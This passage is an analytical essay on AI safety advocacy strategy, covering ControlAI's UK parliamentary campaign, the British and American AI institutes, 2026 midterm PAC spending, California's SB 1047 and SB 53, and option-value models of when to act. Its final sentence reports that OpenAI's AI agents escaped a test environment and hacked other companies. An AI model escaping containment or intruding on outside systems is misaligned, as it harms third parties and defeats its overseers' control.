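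Terry Moe argued in 1989 that opponents too weak to block a new agency are often strong enough to weaken its design, and gave the US Consumer Product Safety Commission as one example. If he is right, a cautious group that stays out of the drafting leaves it to the agency's opponents as well as its careless supporters.

### ControlAI in the British Parliament

Alfour's February 2026 account of ControlAI is the most detailed recent version of the ceding argument. Alfour, who devised the group's plan, thought most lawmakers had never heard of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) or the risk of extinction. Other organisations acted as if the difficulty were persuading lawmakers, so they worried about looking respectable and staying inside the Overton window, the range of ideas politicians can discuss without seeming extreme. Many experts told ControlAI that its subject was far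 outside that window, and some mentioned "downside risks".

ControlAI's staff got the 150 briefings and 112 supporters by sending cold emails to politicians and briefing those who answered. Alfour complains that the field could have done this much earlier but started ten years too late, while AI companies got a head start. As a result, in Alfour's view, the public and the people in power are now hearing about extinction with no groundwork laid.

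One commenter was unimpressed, counting only about 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 signatories. The rest were members of the House of Lords or of the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish assemblies. The commenter looked up five of the MPs at random and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. The commenter also argued that getting 35 signatures on a statement critical of AI could not be very hard, since 33 MPs had signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots that same month.

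Alfour answered that the post was meant to show that experts had wrongly declared the subject off-limits, not to report on ControlAI's impact. Alfour also cited the briefings and two debates in the House of Lords that January. The commenter replied that the Lords have little power and debate five to ten subjects every working day. The commenter allowed that some of the experts may have been mistaken, but said nobody had shown that ControlAI's approach worked better than quieter efforts, such as winning more support for the government's AI institute.

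Alfour has the stronger case in the narrower dispute, since more than a hundred politicians did listen and sign. But that is little evidence of how much the field lost by not asking them sooner. The Lords debates are weak evidence too. Hansard (2026) records a full debate on 8 January, in which Lord Fairfax asked ministers to protect humanity from superintelligence and feared that only about five years remained to do so. The other occasion, on 26 January, was apparently only an oral question.

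*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that the number of supporters had since grown to 125 by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so roughly 46 were MPs, about 7% of the Commons. About three full-time staff did the work. Of the politicians who had a meeting and did not already support the cause, nearly half then signed. lgonza and a co-author declare a conflict of interest, because they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They compared the campaign with eight others, three of which appear here.

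| Campaign | Supporters at Westminster | Time taken | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, on superintelligence | 93, about half of them MPs | 16 months | A bill that the government does not support |
| Zero Hour, on climate and nature | 246, including 192 MPs | About 5½ years | Its bill stalled in the Commons in 2025 |
| People's Pledge, for a vote on leaving the European Union | 87 MPs | About a year | A referendum in 2016 |
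| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3½ years | The Climate Change Act of 2008 |

ControlAI recruited quickly for a small team with an unfamiliar subject. But the number of signatures doesn't reliably predict what a campaign will achieve. Zero Hour had more than twice as many MPs as the People's Pledge and achieved much less. By ControlAI's own count in *Superintelligent AI*, the British total was still "over 125" some months later, though by then the group had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries.

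In September the campaign moved from statements to legislation when the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI had drafted the bill, which was of a kind that very rarely becomes law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused but was still considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

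Then on 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned of systems that could build themselves. That is close to ControlAI's message, and would have sounded strange from a prime minister two years earlier. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, but so had others, and events had also done much to persuade him. Burnham cited conversations with AI companies and the government's own experts, and a recent cyberattack on the welfare ministry. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, credits Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from the company with bringing superintelligence to wide public attention.

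The evidence is firmer for klevanoff's second step, that others fill the space cautious people leave. In the British government's published records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and industry or its allies. ControlAI had about one. In the department responsible for AI, industry outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one, and Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had more meetings (37) than all non-industry groups together (28). Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and ControlAI was concentrating on backbenchers, but the records still show that discussions about AI continue while cautious people deliberate.

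### The British and American AI institutes

By 2023, governments were founding new institutions for AI safety, so we can test the claim about institutions directly. In Britain, people from AI safety were involved in these institutions from the beginning.

The British institute began in April 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just published an article opposing the race to build "God-like AI". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined its advisory board, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI and DeepMind, became its research director. That November, at the Bletchley summit, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

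The institute has since kept testing advanced models through changes of government, prime minister and name. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and in February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would concentrate on crime and national security, leaving aside bias and free speech. Its briefing was one of Burnham's reasons for speaking out in November 2026. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute told Burnham in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems.

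However, the institute has only an advisory role, and Burnham could only ask companies to cooperate with it. Ministers also point to it when lawmakers press them to do more. In the January exchange recorded in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the government answered that the institute helps it assess emerging risks. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in July another minister praised the institute as "world-leading" while describing a forthcoming law intended to promote economic growth. A government can use an institution founded by safety-minded people as a reason not to pass the laws that some of them want.

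The American institute had a harder time. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Christiano became its head of AI safety the following spring. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test new models before release. Its director left within weeks of President Trump taking office in January 2025. In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre still continued to test models, and that autumn it published a critical evaluation of systems from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

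In both countries the word "safety" disappeared and the testing continued. These are only two cases, but they fit the research on framing and laws fairly well, since the technical work has so far lasted longer than its description. The new description still matters because it influences who gets the next task. In October 2026 a new American body, the Super Intelligence Force, met for the first time and commissioned a report on AI risks, including the control of models. The Force assigned the setup of incident reporting to Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who had become a senior Pentagon official.

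The British institute fits Flynn's advice to build skills and positions first just as well as it fits the case for acting early. When ministers wanted an institute in 2023, a small number of researchers had already spent years on the right questions. Nobody can know who would have staffed it without them. The most likely candidates are civil servants and cybersecurity specialists, who might have built something competent but been much less interested in loss of control. The example does count against cautious people staying out of government until the strategy is clear, but Flynn never recommended that.

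### The 2026 midterms

In American elections the AI industry moved first. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It is a super PAC, which means it can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. Its donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Hashim and Irwin (2026) recall in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group looked likely to dominate the midterms. If well-funded early movers usually set the terms, Leading the Future should have done so.

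*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by the AI industry's groups at $27.9 million by November 2026, against $44.4 million by groups that wanted tighter rules. Leading the Future, an industry group, entered three competitive races in the general election and lost all of them. Two populist groups, which drew on teachers' unions, tech workers and Democratic donors, opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. Voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

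The Public First network, which is closest to the AI safety field, had more mixed results. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was an exception. A Democratic landslide would have produced this pattern whatever anyone spent on AI, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and the landslide are hard to separate. In one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes except in some local contests.

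The elections therefore tell us little about what campaign money buys, but they are strong evidence that the field is contested. They also suggest that a late start isn't fatal, since Public First began several months after Leading the Future and caught up within a year. It caught up partly because Anthropic gave $40 million to its non-profit arm, so it is an odd example of cautious outsiders reclaiming a subject from industry. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, describe the spending as a reflection of political divisions within the industry.

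The safety field's frame did not clearly win either. The populist groups think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself, and one of them says its goal is to make AI money "politically toxic". Voters who reject a data centre may be thinking about their electricity bills. The next Congress will probably take up AI legislation, and Hashim expects a bill with tough safety standards and mandatory testing within months. Lawmakers may also consider data-centre moratoria and strict liability for developers, which Flynn in 2017 thought nobody could yet confidently recommend. Whoever helps write these laws now will be choosing rules that could last for decades, which is the situation klevanoff had in mind.

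### Can an early start do harm?

Nobody seems to have answered klevanoff at length for the cautious side, so the reply below is a reconstruction. It includes the concession that early framings and institutions can last.

If framings last, bad ones can last too, including those that well-meaning people choose. klevanoff wanted policymakers to see AI as a safety problem rather than a source of military advantage, but a speaker can't control which part of a message an official will remember. Someone who learns that AI might become powerful enough to overwhelm humanity may conclude that their own country had better build it first. This was one reason to fear wide attention in 2017. The danger is plausible but very hard to trace, since governments had heard about AI's military uses from many other people.

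A frame can also set potential allies against each other. Breese describes British legislators in October 2026 as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harms that AI already causes, such as damage to mental health. More than three years after the extinction statement, its framing was still in dispute. A message that covered both kinds of harm from the start might have brought in more supporters, or it might have been too vague to interest anybody.

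Getting involved early can also provoke opponents. When Christiano's appointment at NIST became known in March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some staff were threatening to resign because they feared that links to effective altruism would damage the agency's objectivity. The founders of Leading the Future presented it as an answer to an organised effort to slow AI down. Safety advocates had helped create that impression, though companies with so much at stake would probably have gone into politics anyway.

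The clearest case of provocation comes from the AI industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the industry's super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties. One of them, Leading the Future, had displayed its wealth early and very publicly, which gave its opponents something to campaign against and raise money on. A safety group that arrived with the same fanfare might meet the same reaction, a possibility klevanoff doesn't consider in the comment.

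The reply works best against the argument that cautious people shouldn't leave publicity to others. It is much weaker against the argument for being present when others design an institution or draft a bill, because they will go ahead with or without cautious people. Someone who stays away for fear of entrenching a bad rule has to compare that rule with the one the others are likely to write. In 2017 a cautious person could still hope that nobody would write any rules for years. That hope is no longer reasonable in Washington, where a new Congress is about to take up AI.

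## How far does reversibility narrow the argument?

Even someone who accepts that Congress will write AI laws with or without cautious people may think that some steps deserve a long wait. A defender of deliberation can therefore limit the argument to actions that are hard to undo. On this version, advocates should deliberate for a long time before taking such actions, but they could support a trial scheme, or a law that expires after two years, with much less preparation.

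This reply to the critics is a reconstruction, but most of its reasoning comes from Schubert and Garfinkel's *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), which is about the strategy of the effective altruism movement. The paper begins with the example of a white cloth, which its owner can dye black at any time but would find much harder to make white again. Similarly, a movement without party ties can ally itself with a party whenever it likes, but may struggle to end the association. Schubert and Garfinkel thought the same might be true of growing large, or of giving up strict standards of honesty.

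Schubert and Garfinkel define the reversibility of a decision as the inverse of the direct cost of going back, so it is zero if nobody can go back at all. A neutral movement can easily become partisan when a good opportunity arises, so it gives up few of the opportunities open to a partisan one. A partisan movement, however, loses opportunities open to a neutral one, such as attracting recruits of all political views. They add that people usually know least about the strategies that would be hardest to undo, because they have never tried them.

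Their last point is less comforting for cautious people, because it implies that holding back once doesn't keep a field neutral for good. If a movement keeps getting chances to take an irreversible step, and the probability of taking it never falls below some minimum, it will almost certainly take the step eventually. At 5% a year, for example, the chance that it has done so reaches 92% after 50 years.

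### Where option value comes from

The underlying idea comes from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied when to develop land that nobody could later restore. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) sets out the simplest version of the model. In each of two periods, the owner can preserve or develop the land, but development is permanent. Between the periods, the owner learns what each choice would be worth in the second.

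OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains the model with a forest that farmers could clear. Using invented numbers, suppose the farmland would be worth 50 in each of two periods. The forest is worth 10 in the first period. In the second, there is a 50% chance that it turns out to contain valuable genetic material and is worth 150, and a 50% chance that it is still worth 10. Clearing it today is worth 100, and keeping it for good is worth 10 + 80 = 90 on average, so an ordinary comparison favours clearing it.

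But the owner could keep the forest for one period, find out what it is worth, and clear it only if the answer is 10. That plan is worth 10 + ½ × 150 + ½ × 50 = 110, which is better than either commitment. If *a* and *b* are the second-period values of preserving and developing, the information is worth

*E*[max(*a*, *b*)] − max(*E*[*a*], *E*[*b*]),

where *E* means the average over what might happen. Here that is 100 − 80 = 20. Economists call this the option value, or quasi-option value. It is never negative, because an owner who learns something can always ignore it.

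Irreversibility alone doesn't produce this result. Fisher stresses that postponing has value only if the owner learns something in the meantime. If the owner in the example learned nothing, keeping the forest for a period would be worth 90, and clearing it at once would be better. Schubert and Garfinkel similarly argue that reversibility doesn't matter to people in a movement who already know how good their strategies are or have no way of finding out.

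Economists have rarely measured option value. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth. But in a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, people seemed to put a very high value on the chance to learn more before committing. There is no comparable estimate for a bill or an open letter.

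Ben Bernanke (1980) argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. The inequality in the act-or-wait model has the same structure.

### How much reversibility is enough?

In that model's earlier examples, nobody could undo any of the harm, so *r* was 0. The table keeps the 60% chance of success, the benefit of 100 and the loss of 200, and varies the rest.

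| Share of harm undone (*r*) | Share of benefit kept (*k*) | Cost of others acting (*C*) | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −20 | 48 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 20 | 48 | Wait |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 44 | 48 | Wait, narrowly |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 10 | 44 | 38 | Act |
| 0 | 0.2 | 35 | −20 | −23 | Act, narrowly |

Reversibility makes a large difference. When people can undo 80% of the harm, the advantage of waiting shrinks from 68 to 4, and even slight damage by others is enough to make acting better. In general, acting beats waiting once *r* is greater than

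1 − [*p*(1 − *k*)*B* + *C*] / [(1 − *p*)*L*].

With these numbers, the threshold is 0.85 if nobody else acts in the meantime and 0.725 if others do damage of 10. But if delay has no downside, the threshold is 1. A defender who limits the argument to irreversible actions must therefore also admit that waiting loses something, because otherwise the limit excludes almost nothing.

The last row shows the opposite mistake. The harm there is irreversible, but a late launch keeps only a fifth of the benefit and others do damage of 35, so acting is slightly better. Irreversibility is a reason to compare the two losses carefully, but that comparison can favour acting.

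The table also leaves out the cost of undoing a loss. Suppose the sponsors can undo 80% of the loss of 200, but only by spending 60 on lawyers, apologies and a second campaign. Their total loss is 40 + 60 = 100, the same as if they could undo half the original loss for free. This lowers the value of acting from 44 to 20.

On the historical cases, the narrower rule does better than the strong version. The biologists of 1974 could have lifted their moratorium whenever they liked, so the rule wouldn't have required them to wait. A government could have repealed a mistaken ban on CFC sprays, while the CFCs themselves would have stayed in the air for decades. The founders of the AI companies, on the other hand, were doing something hard to undo, so the rule would have applied to them. (It is easier to get these cases right when we already know how they ended.)

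But the CFC verdict depends on what has to be reversible. Repealing the ban would not have restored the reputations of the scientists who had called for it. An action is *legally reversible* if somebody can repeal or revoke it, *politically reversible* if parties and interest groups will consider a different proposal afterwards, and *reputationally reversible* if people stop holding it against those who backed it. Two recent American cases show that an action can be reversible in one sense but not in another.

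### The 2023 executive order

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required leading companies to share safety-test results with the federal government. Legally, the order was about as easy to reverse as a national policy can be. According to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, in an order that also cancelled many of Biden's other actions.

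Reporting of test results stopped immediately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). But agencies had already finished much of the work the order assigned to them. In IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, expected the completed recommendations and reports to stay in place unless agencies worked to replace them. The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* notes that the AI Safety Institute had a separate legal foundation. The institute survived under a new name.

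The political effects are much less clear. Some people in AI safety think the order did lasting damage. They say advocates took technocratic proposals to the administration then in power, and when it adopted some of them, Republicans who had been fairly neutral turned against the cause. Others think Republicans rejected the order mainly because it was Biden's, and that this kind of opposition is weak. In 2025, they pointed to Republican interest in protecting AI whistleblowers. An advocate who talked to Republican congressional staff that year found them waiting for the president's position, not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks.

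The revocation fits both accounts. Trump had promised it during the campaign, which suggests that AI rules had become a partisan target, but he cancelled the order together with dozens of unrelated ones. Later events slightly favour the second account. By October 2026, under the same president, the Super Intelligence Force was commissioning its report on AI risks. If the order did cause Republican opposition, that opposition didn't prevent this.

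The order also affected the field's reputation, at least with some people. The Washington Times (2025) quotes a social media post by Bob Gourley, a former technology chief at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who welcomed the revocation and described the order as the work of "AI doomers & decels" ("decels" are people who want to decelerate AI). Although Biden had signed the order, Gourley still blamed the safety field after it was revoked. One post can't show how common this view was or how long it lasted.

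If the order did make AI safety partisan, more time for research might not have helped. An executive order has no co-sponsors, so longer deliberation could not have added Republican ones. The remedy would have been a different kind of action, such as a bill with sponsors from both parties. A bill might have taken longer, but it would have been harder for one president to cancel.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

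California is a better test of whether a public failure prevents later attempts. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required outside audits of the most advanced AI models and made developers liable for some harms. Technology companies lobbied hard against it, and prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. In September Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the most advanced models could give the public "a false sense of security".

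The failure of California's Senate Bill 1047 is close to what the asymmetric-harm argument warns about, because the bill was prominent, people associated it with AI safety, and it failed after a bitter dispute. Two early commentaries were still fairly hopeful. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024) thought the bill had exposed divisions among AI experts but that supporters of regulation could learn from it. In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, Bailey (2024) predicted that the veto might lead to more pragmatic safety policies. Both commentaries were written within three weeks of the veto, so hindsight did not influence them.

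They were largely right. Newsom had announced a group of experts in the veto message, and the group helped lay the groundwork for the next bill, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reports that Wiener introduced SB 53 in February 2025, the experts published their final report in June, and Wiener's office then amended the bill to match their recommendations more closely. The legislature passed it with votes from both parties, according to *What They Are Saying* from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, and in the announcement by the Office of the Governor of California (2025) Wiener thanked him for helping to refine it. Anthropic endorsed the new bill and mentioned the lessons of the previous attempt.

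SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It is weaker than SB 1047, and San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* criticises it for trading away safety and liability provisions. SB 53 kept SB 1047's focus on the most advanced models, even though Newsom had criticised that focus in his veto message. The blogger Zvi had insisted in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that this focus was essential, because nobody could enforce restrictions on how people used a dangerous model once it existed.

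The failure of SB 1047, and any reputational damage it caused, did not stop the same senator from getting another bill signed by the same governor within a year. SB 1047 even led to the kind of deliberation that cautious people want. If the governor had never received it, he might not have asked leading experts for a report on advanced AI.

It is harder to say whether the first attempt, SB 1047, was worthwhile. It may have made a modest law look reasonable by comparison. Or perhaps it alarmed the industry so much that a stronger law became impossible, and without it a better-prepared bill in 2025 would have kept some form of liability. We can't tell which from one case in one state. If laws persist as Freitas-Groff found, the weaker requirements may last for decades, though Californians can build on them.

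### When waiting is the irreversible choice

The distinction helps cautious people only if waiting is easier to undo than acting. Economist Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". A power company can't recover money spent on equipment to clean its smoke, which is a reason to wait for better information. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which is a reason to act before more build up.

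In Pindyck's model, a government can pay a fixed, unrecoverable amount to end all emissions of a pollutant. The damage from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably, and the government should act once that damage reaches a threshold. Uncertainty multiplies the ordinary cost-benefit threshold by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as the damage becomes more volatile. With an interest rate of 4%, and damage that has no trend but typically varies by 20% a year, γ is 2 and the threshold doubles, which gives the government a strong reason to wait.

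If the damage has no trend, however, the threshold is also proportional to the interest rate plus the rate at which the pollution disappears. If the pollution lasts forever instead of disappearing at 4% a year, the threshold halves. In this example, permanence exactly cancels the extra caution due to uncertainty.

Defenders of deliberation worry about actions that, like an unrecoverable expense, are hard to reverse, such as passing a law that nobody can easily repeal. Critics reply that waiting can also allow harms that, like pollution, are hard to undo. A company may publish a dangerous model that anyone can copy, or lawmakers may pass somebody else's bad bill. We can't use the mathematics to decide between the two sides until somebody estimates how large and how lasting these harms are.

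Sceptics of regulation also appeal to irreversibility. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours that his big concern was that "we'll lock ourselves in" to a bad dynamic and bring about the world people want to avoid. This concern is a reason for care with early AI rules, but it would apply equally to a hasty federal law that stopped states from making any.

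### Learning from small mistakes

Even when waiting does no damage, sponsors may learn less from it than from trying. klevanoff's advice to make reversible mistakes early, while they are small, is strongest when research can't settle whether an initiative is good. In the first row of the table, if research would reveal nothing, acting is worth −20 and launching late is worth −32, so the sponsors should give up. But if they could first try the initiative at a tenth of its full size, the trial would have an expected value of −2. If the trial reveals whether the initiative is good, the sponsors can then launch only if it is, which is worth 48 even with the delay, so the whole plan is worth 46.

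MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, recommends pilots for risky actions. The post adds that delay can help even without learning, if the action will become more beneficial in the meantime. Schubert and Garfinkel also suggest small-scale tests, especially before decisions that are hard to undo. A state law can serve as a pilot for a national one as long as a failure in the state does only local damage, which is least likely when the state law has national attention.

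### Can anyone tell beforehand?

In 2023 it was clear that a later president could revoke Biden's order, but nobody could have said with much confidence whether the order would turn Republicans against AI safety. Even after the order was revoked, people disagreed about whether it had. Legal reversibility is usually the easiest kind to judge, but it is a poor guide to the other two.

People can also overestimate how long their effects will last. MichaelA imagines a group that makes politicians pay more attention to an issue and then regrets it. Politicians may turn to other priorities once the group stops promoting the issue. Or their attention may keep growing for reasons that would have applied anyway, in which case the group's own effect still fades. The second seems likely for the AI statements of 2023. MichaelA is less hopeful about deliberately undoing an effect. A group could explain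 its change of mind to the people it had persuaded, but the other methods MichaelA could think of seemed ineffective or required misleading people.

Schubert and Garfinkel treat uncertainty about reversibility as a possible reason to wait. The model only partly supports this. Suppose that a late launch keeps 80% of the benefit, others do damage of 30, and *r* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Acting is worth 20 on average and waiting is worth 18, so the sponsors should act despite the uncertainty. If a quick inquiry could tell them what *r* was, they would act if it was 0.9, which is worth 52, and wait if it was 0.1, which is worth 18. That plan is worth 35 on average, 15 more than acting without the inquiry. This justifies a short investigation of one question, such as asking legislators from both parties how they would react to a failed bill, but not waiting until the whole strategy is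 clear.

### Who gets to use the option?

In the forest example, the owner who waits also makes the later decision. Karnofsky thinks the analogy with policy fails on this point. When Rob Wiblin suggested preparing policies both to centralise and to spread out control of AI, and choosing between them later, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that option value in policy is "kind of a bad concept". A company that keeps its options open will make the later choice itself, but advocates who give a government new options leave the choice to somebody else, so Karnofsky doesn't consider providing those options neutral.

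The formula for option value can fail because it takes the maximum of *a* and *b*, which assumes that whoever decides will pick the better one. Suppose that a new owner will decide what happens to the forest after the first period, and will always choose what the first owner considers worse. Waiting is then worth only 10 + ½ × 50 + ½ × 10 = 40, far less than the 100 from clearing the forest at once. Most governments choose less reliably than the first owner but better than the second, so the option is usually worth something in between.

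Supporters of the executive order may have wanted a rule that later officials could correct as they learned more, but Trump's reason for revoking it wasn't that research had shown it to be a mistake. Revoking it ended whatever good the reporting requirement was doing, as well as any harm. In the model, *r* measures only how much harm people can undo, but opponents can use the same legal powers to undo a benefit.

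In the talk *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, Eckerström Liedholm argues that reversible interventions are better if future people will understand more, because they can then correct mistakes. If future people will have worse values, it may be better if they can't reverse what we do. An advocate who expects a better-informed and well-meaning Congress in five years should therefore want an AI law to include an expiry date, while one who expects a Congress captured by the industry should try to leave it out.

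## Do visibility and the actor's credibility narrow it further?

An expiry date on a mistaken law doesn't limit how many people notice the mistake or whom they blame for it. A defender of deliberation can therefore narrow the argument further, by visibility and by actor credibility. *Visibility* is how widely people notice an action and how far they hold its failure against the whole field. *Actor credibility* is how far the relevant audience trusts the actor's competence and motives. On this version, which is again a reconstruction, an obscure think tank could publish a proposal after a week's thought, while a famous or widely distrusted group should deliberate for much longer before launching a national campaign.

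### How a failure spreads

Visibility matters because a public failure also harms other people. Suppose a campaign has a 60% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 40% chance of doing its sponsors 50 units of harm. Its expected value is 60 − 20 = 40. Now suppose that if it fails and outsiders blame the whole field, everyone else's work suffers another 200 units of harm. If failure is certain to bring that blame, the expected value falls to 60 − 0.4 × 250 = −40. The campaign is worth running only if the chance of blame after a failure is below one half. But publicity usually raises the benefit as well. If it doubles the benefit to 200, the expected value is 120 − 100 = 20 even when failure is certain to bring blame.

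Outsiders don't always blame a field for what one member says. In a 2017 experiment, John Kotcher and colleagues showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from plain information to support for a specific policy. People trusted the scientist less only when he called for more nuclear power plants. None of the statements significantly changed their trust in climate scientists generally.

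Taking sides between political parties seems to be riskier. Floyd Zhang (2023) surveyed more than 4,000 Americans and told some of them that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal much less, asked for fewer of its articles about vaccines, and had less trust in scientists in general. Biden supporters hardly changed their views. Neither experiment was about a failed campaign, but together they suggest that partisanship spreads blame more than advocacy does.

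Credibility matters because people judge a message partly by who delivers it. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. They attributed an article about atomic submarines, for example, to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across several topics, a net 23% of students moved towards the article's view when they trusted the source, and only 7% when they didn't. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because the students remembered the arguments better than the sources. A distrusted messenger can therefore make a sound message less persuasive, at least to an audience that has to decide soon.

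However, waiting does not obviously remedy distrust. A distrusted group has to do something to earn trust, and in the meantime it could ask someone else to deliver the message.

### Leicht's case against a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht used both ideas to argue that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. At the time, groups such as PauseAI, which organises protests for a halt to advanced AI development, were growing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were also about to publish a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

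One reason was that politicians would suspect that the support was orchestrated. That summer 99 senators had voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht thought public opposition had swayed them because they believed it was genuine. Politicians care about 5,000 activists less for their votes than as a sign of what many other voters think. If safety organisations had recruited the activists, they would be a less reliable sign, and politicians might dismiss spontaneous support too. Leicht reported that senior officials were already tracking safety funders and discounting advice connected to them.

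Leicht also worried that protests would hurt expert advocates, who work through research and quiet negotiation. Most outsiders know little about AI safety, so they would judge it by the protests, and opponents would use the protesters' excesses against the whole field. Leicht knew of research showing that radical groups can help moderate ones, but only when the public sees the two as clearly distinct. That seemed unlikely if the same funders paid for both.

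The final worry was path dependence. Useful AI policy changes as the technology does, but a movement finds it hard to change its demands without splitting. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have been stuck with an unworkable demand by 2025. Road-safety campaigners can point to falling deaths when they move from seat belts to speed limits, but AI safety campaigners can't show that the risk of extinction has fallen. Leicht expected other causes, such as jobs or the environment, to take over the movement.

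Leicht still wanted action, but from narrow groups that speak for a real constituency. As a model, Leicht cited Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned against AI-generated images of child abuse.

A year later, part of the prediction had come true. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes social media users who accused people warning about AI of running a paid influence campaign, and says these arguments had swayed several politicians and the White House. Johnston, who founded an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, thinks industry insiders did much to spread the accusation, but accepts that well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI. The targets included organisations and former employees of AI companies. Opponents can evidently make this charge against almost any advocate, so avoiding a mass movement would have given the field only partial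 protection.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives the opposing case. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, argued, much as klevanoff had, that whichever organised groups turn up will shape what Congress does. McCoy did not expect the field ever to match the industry's money and influence without joining forces with people who care about jobs, surveillance or their children. Leicht would presumably reply that the resulting laws would be about those subjects instead.

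### Two warnings from 2023

People in AI safety had worried about publicity before. One of them wrote on a forum for effective altruists, soon after the two AI statements of 2023, that the recent outreach "may have been too successful too soon".

The writer thought that AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, but that the public was hearing a much more urgent message. By 2028 people might have seen many benefits from AI, some ordinary harms and no catastrophe. The alarm of 2023 would look silly, and leaders who had staked their reputations on it would be reluctant to listen again, just as the serious danger began. The writer did not say the outreach had been wrong, but advised being open about the uncertain timing, not gloating, and working with researchers who study AI's present harms, since they might look right in five years.

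One commenter replied that even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years away, AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people would remember 2023 as a false alarm. The writer considered this plausible or even likely. Someone else was less reassured, because the public might worry less if AI became impressive without doing great damage.

It isn't 2028 yet, but the false-alarm scenario now looks much less likely. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

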